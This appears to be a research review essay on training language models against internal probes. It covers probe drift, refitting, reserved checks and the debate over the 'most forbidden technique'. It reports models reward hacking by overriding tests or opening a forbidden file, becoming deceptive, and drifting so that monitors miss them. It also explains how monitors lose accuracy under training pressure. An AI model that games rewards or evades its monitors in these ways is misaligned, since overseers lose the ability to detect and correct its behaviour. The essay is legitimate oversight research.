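Eleven months earlier, the same three researchers had published a pilot, *Steering RL Training* (2025), which reached nearly the opposite conclusion about probes. In the same kind of programming task, a penalty based on a probe eliminated cheating in all three runs. The probe was only 80% accurate during training, but it worked better than a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, under which one run in three still cheated. Penalties also worked better than screening, which failed in one of the three runs that used a probe.

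| | Pilot | November study, main probe |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per condition | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 |
| What the probe learned from | Cheating on similar programming problems | Other kinds of deception |
| AUROC on programming answers | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Result of the penalty | No run cheated | Most runs cheated |

Most of the difference probably comes from the probe's training data. When Wong and colleagues used a specialized probe again in November, it still suppressed cheating. Chance may also have contributed. If a method fails in 30% of runs, three runs will show no failure about 34% of the time (0.7³). *Steering RL Training* reports that results varied a lot between seeds.

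The pilot also didn't measure representation drift, so its successful runs could have had the same problem as the seven November runs, in which a specialized probe prevented cheating but drifted by −0.32. The pilot is good evidence that a penalty can change behaviour, but it can't show that the probe was still useful for oversight afterwards.

It also found that even with perfect labels, screening let cheating rise to 0.9%, while penalties kept it at about 0%. Screening dropped every successful cheat but didn't discourage failed attempts, so attempts became more common and some succeeded. Penalties may therefore be better for stopping a behaviour, and screening better for preserving the probe.

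### Has the model changed what it treats as deceptive?

Wong and colleagues interpret the drift as the model learning to evade the probe. In a reply posted under the pilot, one of the researchers who wrote *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim, Gleave and Cundy, 2026) offers another explanation of the November results. The researcher argues that training on cheating outputs changes what the model treats as deceptive, so a deception probe gives cheating a lower score because the model no longer represents it as deception, not because training has targeted the probe.

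To test this, the replier asked models 20 questions about whether it is acceptable to override a test, and measured the change in the probe's score:

| Training | Change in probe score | Answers endorsing the override |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning without a probe | −0.17 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning with a probe penalty | −0.25 | 14 |
| Fine-tuning on outputs from the penalty runs | −0.27 | 12 |
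| Fine-tuning on cheating outputs the original model wrote on request | −0.13 | 10 |

The second row is the most informative because about two-thirds of the drift appeared in training that involved no probe, so the penalty can't be its only cause. In the fourth row, fine-tuning a model to imitate the outputs, with no monitor present, was enough to reproduce the full drift. However, the penalty had already influenced those outputs, so this comparison doesn't separate their effect from the probe's. The last row avoids that problem because the probe had no influence on the text, and the drift was about half as large.

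The reply describes this as a quick experiment. The quiz is short, and the difference between 12 and 14 is two questions. A model's answers about cheating also may not match what it does, as Kocielnik and colleagues found for risk-taking.

Two of the November results are hard to explain by changed beliefs alone. First, the specialized probe drifted by −0.32 on new seeds although cheating never took hold, so the model had few successful cheats to learn from. That probe detected a particular way of cheating rather than deception in general, and a model can stop treating an act as deceptive while still representing the act. Second, there was no drift in the screening runs where the model learned to cheat. This result is weaker evidence, because screening leaves only cheating that the probe already scored low, and low scores have little room to fall.

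Both processes may contribute to the drift. Imitating cheating could produce some drift in any run that cheats, and a penalty could add more. Repeating the penalty runs with the probe on a frozen copy would be a good way to separate the two, because a change in the trained model's activations would then earn no reward. If these models cheated as often and drifted as much as in the original runs, the outputs would be the likely cause, but if they drifted much less, the likely cause would be the link between their own activations and the reward.

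Another test would use two equally accurate probes that rely on different directions and include only one in the reward. A change in what the model treats as deceptive should lower both probes' scores by similar amounts, while pressure on the probe in the reward should lower that probe's score more. The reply reports some evidence of a broad change, including a large shift at a layer that no probe monitored and a very similar shift in models trained without a probe.

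What a developer should do depends on the cause of the drift. If the cause is the reward's link to the model's own activations, a frozen copy or screening should prevent most of it. If the cause is imitating cheating, neither would be enough, because a model that cheats in ways the probe misses would still learn from those outputs. The developer would then have to stop the cheating early, for example by fixing the tests, or use a probe that detects the act of replacing tests, whether or not the model regards that as deceptive.

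## If the original probe fails after training, can a new one replace it?

The original probe can fail because training has shifted the activations it reads, even if the model still represents the concept. In most experiments so far, a new probe fitted to the trained model was about as accurate as the original had been before training. But most of the training runs were short, and the researchers already had labelled examples of the behaviour, which someone looking for an unknown problem would not have.

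### Three possible outcomes

Take the earlier probe for false claims, with w = (2, 1), b = −5.5 and a threshold of zero. Before training, honest statements average (1, 1) and score −2.5, while false claims average (3, 2) and score 2.5. Here are two ways in which training could change this:

| Honest average | False average | Old probe's scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 1) | (1.5, 2) | −5.5 and −0.5 | Lower the threshold to −3 |
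| (1, 1) | (2, −1) | −2.5 and −2.5 | Fit a new probe |

In the top row, the old probe flags nothing at its old threshold but still ranks false claims above honest statements. The overseer can keep the probe by adjusting the threshold, but needs some labelled examples to confirm that the ranking has survived.

In the bottom row, the old probe gives both groups the same score, but a new one with weights (1, −2) separates them easily. Until the overseer fits the new probe, the old one gives false reassurance. Fitting it requires enough fresh labelled examples, and the overseer may need to repeat the work after every further round of training.

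**No linear probe works** if, for example, honest statements are split evenly between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and false claims between (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. A nonlinear probe that multiplies the two coordinates would still separate the groups perfectly. If nonlinear probes fail too, the concept may have disappeared from that layer, and the overseer has to look elsewhere in the model or rely on behavioural tests.

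Fel and colleagues turn this into five levels of monitoring, each of which keeps less of the original monitor:

1. Reuse the original probe.
2. Fit a new linear probe at the same layer.
3. Fit a nonlinear probe at the same layer.
4. Fit a probe at a different layer.
5. Have a different model read the text.

Success at level 5 says nothing about whether the trained model still represents the concept, because another model does the detecting.

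### Rewarding with a probe or training through it

The clearest comparison in Fel and colleagues' paper concerns harmful answers. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its usual refusals, for 50 updates on harmful prompts. An internal harmfulness score was the main training signal, alongside a KL penalty. In some runs the score was only a reward, and in others the gradient also passed through the probe. The team then ran 1,000 held-out answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset with safety labels, through each trained model:

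| Training | AUROC, original probe | AUROC, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| No harmfulness penalty | 0.87 | – |
| Probe's score as a reward | 0.84–0.86 | – |
| Gradient through the probe | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

The original probe lost this accuracy whether the probe used in training stayed fixed or changed with the model. A further test suggests that the gradient caused the loss of accuracy. The researchers started with a training loss that used scores from a frozen copy and changed only how likely the model was to write each word. When they added a gradient through the original probe, its AUROC dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

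Longer training widened the gap between the original probe and refitted ones. After 400 updates through the probe on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87, depending on the layer, and nonlinear ones added only 0.02 to 0.04. Switching to an original probe at another layer would not have helped much, because the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, even though the probe used in training read layer 19. The harmfulness results come from one random seed per setting.

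When a frozen copy supplied the reward, the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral after 400 updates and 0.86 on Llama after 1,000. But few people would want to use the resulting models. Their answers to harmful prompts had become long and repetitive, and Mistral answered only 40% of a set of safe prompts and Llama only 58%.

A reward hacking experiment showed a similar pattern, this time with three seeds. Qwen3.5-9B solved number puzzles and could open a forbidden file that contained the target number. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of runs that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, while every form of internal penalty nearly eliminated this behavior. The original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of bad and good cases it classifies correctly) fell from 98% to 57% when gradients passed through the probe, and to between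 87% and 90% when they did not. Refitted probes reached 97% to 98% in every case.

Here, a probe became less accurate even though it was used only as a reward. The average error rate rose from 2% to at least 10%. That increase matters to anyone relying on a fixed monitor, though it may look small compared with a drop in accuracy to near chance.

For sycophancy, Fel and colleagues instead penalized how much the model's preference between two answers depended on a sycophancy direction. The model could still represent sycophancy as long as it didn't use it to choose. During preference training of OLMo 3 7B, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted probe's stayed perfect. But the test was easy because a probe could identify the label from the wording alone. Every sycophantic reply came from one of five templates, such as an apology, and every firm reply came from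 one of five templates for standing by the answer.

### Fixed probes and updated probes

Fel and colleagues took their method of training through a probe from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by Libon and colleagues. For each token the model writes, the loss is

loss = max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL

where z is the probe's score, and a positive z means harmful or dishonest. (The KL part is measured on ordinary conversations, to preserve the model's other abilities.) A token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, and one that scores −1 or lower adds nothing. Libon and colleagues compared a fixed probe, a probe that they kept updating after each training step, and one that they replaced after each step with a probe trained from scratch. They also tried groups of 16 probes that flag a token if any member does.

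They measured harmfulness on 40 held-out prompts with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 for how far an answer helps with a harmful request:

| Training signal | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Fixed linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Updated group of 16 nonlinear probes | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With the fixed probe, the loss went to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. Scores for harmful and safe text fell together until both were below the threshold. Updating the probe moves its boundary along with the activations, so the model can't keep the loss low this way for long.

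Libon and colleagues' plots show the two kinds of text still well separated after training with a fixed probe, which suggests that the probe would work again with a lower threshold. Fel and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. They found that the AUROC dropped sharply even with a fixed training probe, whereas a uniform fall in scores would have left it unchanged.

For honesty, the team trained Qwen3-14B for 30 steps on cases where it was told to lie, then tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs. Honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with an updated linear probe, 70% with the group of nonlinear probes and 75% with a group of linear probes. The gain is fairly convincing because the test used a different kind of pressure from the training data and the answers stayed coherent.

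After training, new linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before. They detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. These figures are for the best layer in each model. Harmfulness was just as easy to recover after training against a fixed probe.

Libon and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't lose oversight, but this is true only if the overseer refits the probe after training. When Fel and colleagues applied the original probes to models trained this way, the AUROC at the selected checkpoints was 0.64 on Mistral and 0.52 on Llama. A company that kept using its old probe on the Llama model would have had a monitor that performed barely better than chance.

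The harmfulness training also had unintended effects. At the selected checkpoints, at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. The models more often steered towards a harmless topic, pretended to comply without giving anything usable, or, especially in Mistral's case, wrote broken text. Libon and colleagues point out that a probe's score doesn't specify what a good response looks like.

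The improvement was also fragile. Further training on 400 ordinary conversations raised the harmfulness score of one Llama model from 0.09 to 0.83, while Meta's standard Llama, with its usual refusals, stayed at about 0.12.

### Toxicity: preference training and supervised training

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz compared two ways of using a probe on Gemma-3-1B. For preference training, the original model wrote five responses to each toxic comment, and DPO trained it to prefer the response with the lowest toxicity score over the one with the highest. The scores came from a text classifier, one probe, or ten probes, and no gradient passed through the probes.

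| Source of the scores | Toxic responses | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Before training, 23% of responses were toxic. Surprisingly, the probes did worst after training that never used a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training with a probe preserves the features that the probes detect because the model learns to tell apart responses with high and low probe scores.

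Chance could also explain much of this. The study used one seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 15% is four responses. After classifier training, the refitted probes did worse than the held-out ones, which is odd because only the refitted probes were fitted to the trained model. Perhaps the less toxic model produced too few toxic responses to fit a good probe.

In supervised training, the model learned to imitate toxic comments under a loss that included a penalty computed through the probe. Toxic responses rose to 35% with the penalty and 38% without it. The original probe's AUROC was 0.94 with a single-probe penalty and 0.97 without one, and a refitted probe reached 0.97. The direction of the change matches Fel and colleagues' results, but the penalty hardly altered behaviour, so this is a mild test of how training pressure affects a probe.

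### Would constant refitting eventually fail?

In February 2026, before the studies by Fel and Libon and their colleagues appeared, Neel Nanda predicted that after training a model against a fixed probe, a developer could probably fit a new one that worked. Retraining the probe repeatedly during training would make the method more effective, but would eventually produce a model that is hard to probe at all. Each new probe penalizes the form of the concept that linear probes can currently detect, so training would end up favouring forms that no linear probe can detect.

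Libon and colleagues' results support Nanda's claims about the fixed probe and about effectiveness. The best evidence for the eventual failure comes from a toy network that Fel and colleagues trained to predict a label from seven inputs. They erased the direction that carried one input at one location in the network, recalculating that direction every 20 steps.

For about the first 500 steps, the network kept rebuilding the erased input in a linear form. Just before each new erasure, a linear probe explained 89 to 98% of the input's variation. Then the network switched to a form much like the one in the multiplication example. By the end, a linear probe explained only 12 to 27% of the variation, while a nonlinear probe explained about 95%. The network still used the input as well as ever. This happened in all five runs. A researcher who stopped at step 500 would have concluded that refitting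 a linear probe was enough.

Erasing a direction is harsher than penalizing a score, and steps in a toy network don't translate into steps for a language model. In a separate single-seed experiment, the switch happened only when the team recalculated the direction at least every ten steps. But something similar occurred in DINOv2, a real image model trained to tell land birds from water birds. After the researchers erased information about the background at a middle layer, a refitted linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of 0.59, while a nonlinear one had more than 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later.

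The language models have shown only a hint of this. In Libon and colleagues' runs, some later layers became harder to monitor when a new probe replaced the old one after every step, though monitoring still worked at the best layers. The 400-update Mistral run is the strongest evidence against Nanda's prediction, because new linear probes still worked even though the training probe was refitted after every update. However, training through the probe also enlarged the activations, and the procedure ignored tokens whose activations were more than twice the usual size. The training pressure on the concept may therefore have eased well before the run ended.

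None of these experiments is close to the scale of a frontier training run. Libon and colleagues' largest model had 14 billion parameters and trained for 30 steps. Fel and colleagues reduced sycophancy in models with up to 32 billion parameters, but their monitoring results for sycophancy come from a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model. They call frontier scale an open question. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) covers models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and refitting the lie detector to the trained models made no meaningful difference at either size. But that study used the detector to oversee preference learning, which puts less direct pressure on activations than training through a probe.

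The studies also mainly tested the concept they had trained on. Libon and colleagues tried other datasets, but these were still about harmfulness or honesty. A deception probe might stop working after training against harmfulness, and a developer might not think to test it. There is good reason to check, because the judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training still lost accuracy.

### Where do the fresh examples come from?

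Successful training makes bad behaviour rare, which makes a new probe harder to fit. Suppose a probe needs 500 bad outputs. Finding them would require checking about 5,000 outputs if 10% are bad, but about 500,000 if training has cut the rate to 0.1%.

Fel and colleagues avoided this problem by reusing old text. They tested the reward-hacking probes by running transcripts from the original model through the trained one, and tested the harmfulness probes on the BeaverTails answers. Libon and colleagues also fitted their new probes to BeaverTails. Reusing labelled text takes little work, and any developer who has kept such data can do it.

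Refitting a probe to old examples tests whether the trained model's activations still distinguish the old behaviour when the model reads about it. The remaining bad outputs may be of a different kind, particularly if training removed the ones that the original probe could detect. The refitted probe could then have an excellent AUROC on the old examples and miss most of what the trained model still does wrong. To rule this out, the overseer has to find and label some of the trained model's own failures without relying on the probe.

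### Why recovering harmfulness says little about unknown deception

Refitting a probe is easier for harmful answers than for lies, because a person or another model can usually label a harmful answer by reading it. Labelling a lie also requires knowing what the model believes. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a language model judge was the strongest detector overall on one benchmark of lies, but couldn't detect the lies that depended on what the lying model knew.

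Old examples can't fill the gap if nobody has recognized the behaviour. With fewer labelled examples than numbers in an activation, many directions will fit the labels. An overseer can refit on known lies and hope that the probe also catches unknown ones, but the evidence for that is poor:

- In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, the detector ranked lies told on instruction above truthful answers to the same question 90 to 100% of the time. For lies that no instruction had asked for, the figure was 53 to 72%. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged only 9% of these lies from the smaller model and 2% from the larger. The researchers add that the missed lies were subtle, so they don't see this as strong evidence that the detector is broken.
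- Libon and colleagues' refitted honesty probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on lies told on instruction but only about 0.7 on MASK. Training wasn't to blame, since a probe on the original model reached only 0.73 there.
- *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for particular types of deception. In only 8 of 16 cases was the matching probe among the three best at detecting its own type.

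Some of the apparent success may also come from the words in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 conference paper, tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points when the researchers removed text that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions or written reasoning. In a similar example from Libon and colleagues, a trained Llama model answered a request about bombs with a harmless recipe, and a newly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". A probe like this would be least reliable when a model deceives without any sign of it in the text, which is when an overseer would most want to look at activations.

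More varied training data may help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of falsehoods, and reports that they detect sabotage and deception that the model doesn't put into words. If this holds up, overseers could refit a probe on the whole collection after each round of model training, and would have a better chance of catching kinds of lies that the collection doesn't include. But *The Geometry of Lies* cites work by Ying and colleagues, who built models that demonstrably hold the beliefs they deny. Activation-based detectors did much worse on these models, while a judge that read their written reasoning remained accurate.

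*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that probes trained on simple lies might generalize to strategic deception, where a model misleads people in pursuit of a goal. But it argues that researchers currently have no way to test whether they do. This matters most when a refitted probe flags deception and no other test finds anything wrong. A developer would then have to decide whether to delay a release because of a detector that nobody has shown to work on strategic deception.

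## Should developers train on a model's internals?

Training on a model's internals is easiest to justify for faults that the developer can also measure in another way, such as false claims that a fact-checker can look up, and hardest for deception, where an internal signal may be the only evidence. Both sides of the debate accept that a developer needs some check that is not used in training, but they disagree about whether that check has to be the model's internals.

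### The "most forbidden technique"

The phrase comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a March 2025 post. Mowshowitz's rule is to train an AI only on its output, never on the method that produced the output or on what a technique for studying that method finds. In a language model, the method includes its activations and its written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). The technique could be a probe, or a second model that reads the reasoning.

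Mowshowitz was responding to Baker and colleagues' experiments with penalties on written reasoning, but the idea is older. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability".

Nobody could follow the rule strictly. Mowshowitz also counts indirect pressure, meaning any use of a monitor's findings that affects this model or another one. If a monitor reveals that a model cheats by exploiting a bug in a training task, fixing the bug removes cheating that the monitor can detect but leaves any that it can't. OpenAI's researchers said their own fixes might have this effect, though they had found no evidence of it. But a monitor is useless if its alarms never lead to any change. Mowshowitz calls the pressure that such techniques supply "precious" and advises using it wisely, so he seems to favor limiting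 its use rather than banning it.

Some uses consume much more of that budget than others. An April 2026 essay, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, discusses an example from Matt MacDermott in which a developer has a long list of training ideas, and 90% of them produce a misaligned model, one with aims the developer didn't intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer runs the test only at the end and discards the models that fail, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains every model to pass, and a model can easily learn to pass without becoming aligned, the chance stays near 10%.

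Testing only at the end is expensive. Just 18 of the 100 models pass, so the developer would have to train five or six on average to get one that passes. With a frontier model, the developer would be tempted to train on the test instead. The example also assumes that the training ideas succeed or fail independently. If most of them fail for the same reason, trying another one helps little.

### The case against

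Bronson Schoen, in a comment quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, argues that the core issue is having a held-out detector, meaning one not used in training. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations. A developer who trains on activations has no deeper level to check, so if a probe stops finding bad behaviour, they may be unable to tell whether the behaviour has gone.

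The other checks also have gaps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body for large AI developers, treats reading a model's reasoning as one layer of defence among several. This monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning and misses harms that don't. Internals also matter after an incident. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and a company that had trained against its probes would have less reliable evidence about that.

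Schoen also expects companies to adopt any method that is useful enough unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour, and calls this an "inverted burden of proof". Commercial incentives make the problem worse, because a company would see the benefits of a method like RLFR immediately but might not discover for years that the method had damaged a lie detector.

Neel Nanda replied that such damage would be easy to study, and that if Goodfire didn't check, someone else would. Nanda also held critics to a higher standard, requiring them to show that a technique fails at its intended task or breaks interpretability tools that are actually useful.

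Nanda was right that the research would happen. Several teams tested the question within months, but they used small models and short runs. Outsiders can't repeat the tests on a frontier model because they don't have its weights or training code. Only the developer can produce that evidence, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer.

### The case for

In a February 2026 post, Nanda asks critics to apply the same standard to every kind of training. All alignment training optimizes a proxy for good behaviour. Human ratings, for example, can reward answers that only look good. Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals.

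Some proxies are easier to replace than others. After training on ratings, a developer can still test the model with new prompts, check its facts and run its programs. Validated internal signals are much scarcer, so developers lose more if training on one makes it unreliable.

A better argument is that some aims are easier to specify in terms of a model's internals than its behavior. Two models can behave equally well on a test, one because it is honest and the other because it has recognized the test. Raters who see only the answers would reward both equally, but developers could tell the models apart with an accurate probe for test awareness. It is hard to know whether the probe is accurate, particularly if the model has a reason to mislead.

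Nanda also doubted that there was much to lose. In February, he trusted no existing lie detector and thought misuse probes were the only important use of internals up to then. There is more to lose now, because Anthropic runs monitors in production that translate activations into text.

Interpretability includes many methods, and they may not all fail together. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes may still work. If all probes fail, activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations, might still help. Nanda also expects the effect on audits to depend on the purpose of the training. Using internals to make a model write tidier code should damage audits less than using them to make it appear safe. Training against reward hacking falls in between, because it could also affect the detection of deception.

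### Intentional design

Goodfire wants to go further than adding a probe to the reward. In the company's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, chief scientist Tom McGrath proposes choosing what a model learns from each example, an approach he calls intentional design.

Suppose a training text does arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches the model both arithmetic and pirate talk. To separate them, Goodfire compares the gradient with the directions of a sparse autoencoder:

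learning score for a concept = average over tokens of f × (d · g)

Here d is the concept's direction, f is how strongly it is present, and g is the gradient, taken as the change in the activation that would most quickly lower the model's error. At a token where g is (0.5, 2), an arithmetic direction (1, 0) with f = 2 scores 1, and a pirate direction (0, 1) with f = 1 scores 2. The example therefore teaches more pirate talk than arithmetic at that token. A user could ask in plain words for the arithmetic without the pirate talk, and software would turn the request into changes to training. McGrath imagines a language model making such choices for every example, guided by a written constitution.

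McGrath reports that the seemingly obvious method, deleting the pirate part of the gradient so that (0.5, 2) becomes (0.5, 0), fails. The data still rewards pirate talk, so the model finds another way to express it. This is plausible, since Boxo and colleagues found nearly 100 directions for deception in a single model.

McGrath's principle is therefore not to fight gradient descent, the process that adjusts the weights, but to change the training so that it doesn't push the model to learn the unwanted thing. Preventative steering, one of the essay's inspirations, works this way. McGrath says that some ways of changing the gradient have also held up in Goodfire's experiments, but gives no figures. According to the host of The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath and Balsam acknowledge that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

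### When is the wanted behaviour easier to learn?

The principle that training methods shouldn't fight gradient descent can become circular if developers judge whether a method fought gradient descent by whether it worked. To be useful, the principle has to let them predict the result before training starts.

Nanda argues that training tends to take the easiest route to a high reward, so getting around a probe only has to be harder than learning the behaviour developers want, not impossible.

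With a KL penalty, a simple case has an exact answer. Suppose a model's well-rewarded answers are either honest or dishonest in a way the probe misses, and all answers of one kind earn the same reward. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and a KL penalty of weight β, then

final odds = starting odds × e^(reward gap / β)

The odds are the number of missed dishonest answers per honest one, and the reward gap is how much more the dishonest ones earn. With β = 0.05:

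| Reward gap | Final odds if they start at 1 to 60 | Final odds if they start at 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 60 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 8 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 to 1 | 202 to 1 |

Honest behaviour starts well ahead in the middle column, but it stays in the majority only if the reward gap is below about 0.2. Without a KL penalty, any gap eventually costs it that majority. Even if honest behaviour is easy at the beginning, then, it also has to earn nearly as much reward as the dishonesty that the probe misses.

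A developer can estimate both quantities before training by sampling answers from the original model, labelling them without the probe and comparing their rewards. By this estimate, RLFR would have looked fairly safe and the Stanford arithmetic puzzles would have looked dangerous, because only RLFR gave the model an easy, honest way to score well.

This test can miss rare behaviour. Dishonesty that appears once per 10,000 honest answers would probably be absent from a sample of 2,000, yet with a reward gap of 0.5, the formula gives final odds of about 2.2 to 1 in favour of dishonesty. The formula also assumes that the probe always gives the same text the same score, which requires a frozen copy.

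*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who made a similar prediction about written reasoning. They split the reward into one part for the output and one for the reasoning, then judged before training whether the two parts conflicted. As they predicted, the reasoning became harder to monitor when the two parts conflicted.

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models, but his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) describes a design that might avoid the most direct failure. The reward could depend on what a system believes, as long as the reward changed only what the system wants. Byrnes thinks human compassion works roughly this way: believing that a distant friend is suffering feels bad, but the bad feeling doesn't directly change the belief.

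Language models have no known division of this kind. A frozen copy of the model is a rough substitute, since training can't change the activations the probe reads. Byrnes later added that the reward could still reinforce any deception the probe misses, which is also true with a frozen copy.

### What does it take for a check to be independent?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, takes a middle position. He says developers can train on some measures of alignment if they set aside at least one other and train on nothing remotely similar to it. By this standard, they can train on a model's internals as long as a good enough check remains.

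Goodfire suggests dividing the methods by how much compute they take. Training needs methods that take little, such as sparse autoencoders, because they run at every step. A final test happens once, so it can use activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model for a long time. McGrath concedes that many interpretability tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, which limits how different the training and testing methods can be.

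Two monitors can miss the same bad outputs. Suppose each catches 80 out of 100. If their errors are independent, about 4 bad outputs get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 20 do. A developer can use labelled examples to count how many get past both before training.

Two detection methods can also be alike in that training against one damages the other, and counting their errors beforehand doesn't reveal this. Wong and colleagues' reserve judges lost much of their accuracy even though they had no part in the reward. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes how training on outputs alone can make a model's reasoning look safer than it is. To test the effect directly, researchers could take models with known hidden faults, train against one detection method, and measure how well the others still catch the faults that remain.

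Reserving signals for checking a model also has a drawback. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an Anthropic experiment in which training against two different monitors together was safer than training against either alone. Each signal a developer adds to the reward may make the training more robust, but it leaves one fewer for checking the result.

### Are probes safer to train on than written reasoning?

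In July 2026, after Goodfire had reproduced RLFR on Silico, one researcher argued that probes are a safer training signal than a model's written reasoning, because a developer can keep probes from other layers out of training or fit new ones afterwards. If training drives a model's thinking out of its written reasoning, no monitor of that text can recover it. The researcher added that training on probes sacrifices less, since people rely on reading the reasoning but could never read activations.

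An experiment by Fel and colleagues supports the point about fitting new probes. Doing so let them detect harmful answers again, although they had labelled examples to work with. The point about readability has become weaker as the newest models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and tools for translating activations improve. For those models, activations may be more valuable evidence than written reasoning.

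The comparison may also make training on written reasoning look slightly worse than it is. OpenAI showed its monitor only the model's reasoning, not its actions, to isolate the effect on the reasoning. Josh Levy, whose comment *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also cites, suggests that if the monitor had been shown both, the model might have found it easier to do the work honestly than to cheat.

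The argument is therefore strongest when a model still writes out most of its reasoning, the developer keeps that reasoning out of training, and the probe detects something people can label. A hallucination probe can meet all three conditions, while a probe for strategic deception in a model that reasons silently meets none.

### What have laboratories promised?

The clearest public positions concern written reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers recommended against applying strong optimization pressure directly to the reasoning of frontier models. Mowshowitz quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, as saying that Anthropic had said it had the same policy. Neither position settles whether a company may reward a model for a low probe score, and it is unclear whether any large laboratory has a public rule about that.

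Practice has also departed from policy. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to training signals and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error affected far fewer of Opus 4.6's training episodes. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid such exposure.

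These accidents involved text, which is easy to find in a training system. A probe score is a number in a database, so an engineer could add it to a reward or a data filter without knowing that another team was keeping it out of training. A written policy needs software that blocks such uses and records any that occur.

Anthropic uses internals to check its models. In its alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, it experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a model contribute to an output. Using these methods in an assessment doesn't commit Anthropic to keeping them out of training.

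### A protocol: reserve and retest

Kokotajlo's condition can become a procedure that a company follows in every training run:

1. **Record every signal that influences training.** The record should include data filters, screening, steering during training and repairs that followed an alarm, as well as rewards.
2. **Reserve other signals.** For each behaviour that matters, keep at least one test of behaviour and one internal measure, preferably built from different data and by a different method.
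3. **Measure the reserved signals before training.** Use labelled examples and a fixed false positive rate.
4. **Repeat the measurements during and after training.** Test the same old texts, then new outputs from the trained model that people have labelled without using any of the signals.
5. **Stop if the signals diverge.** If the training signal keeps improving and the reserved ones don't, go back to an earlier version and find out why.

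If a company repeatedly checks model versions against its reserved tests and picks the one that scores best, it is selecting for high scores on those tests, which gradually makes them less reliable. It should therefore keep one final test that it runs only on the model it intends to release.

A company might reward a model for low hallucination scores from a probe on a frozen copy of the model, and also want a probe that detects lies. The two probes may be closely related because both learn from false statements, but a lie contradicts what the model believes, while a hallucination can be an honest mistake.

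The company can start by comparing the two probes' weights. If both weight vectors have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, moving an activation 2 units in the direction opposite the hallucination probe's vector lowers the lie detector's score by 1.2. A dot product near zero would be reassuring but wouldn't prove the probes are independent, since training can affect both in other ways.

Suppose the company then gets these results:

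| Measure | Before training | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hallucination score (in the reward) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| False claims per answer, checked by people | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Share of 200 known lies that the lie detector catches | 80% | 79% | 64% |
| Answers that contradict the model's stated beliefs under pressure | 20% | 19% | 20% |

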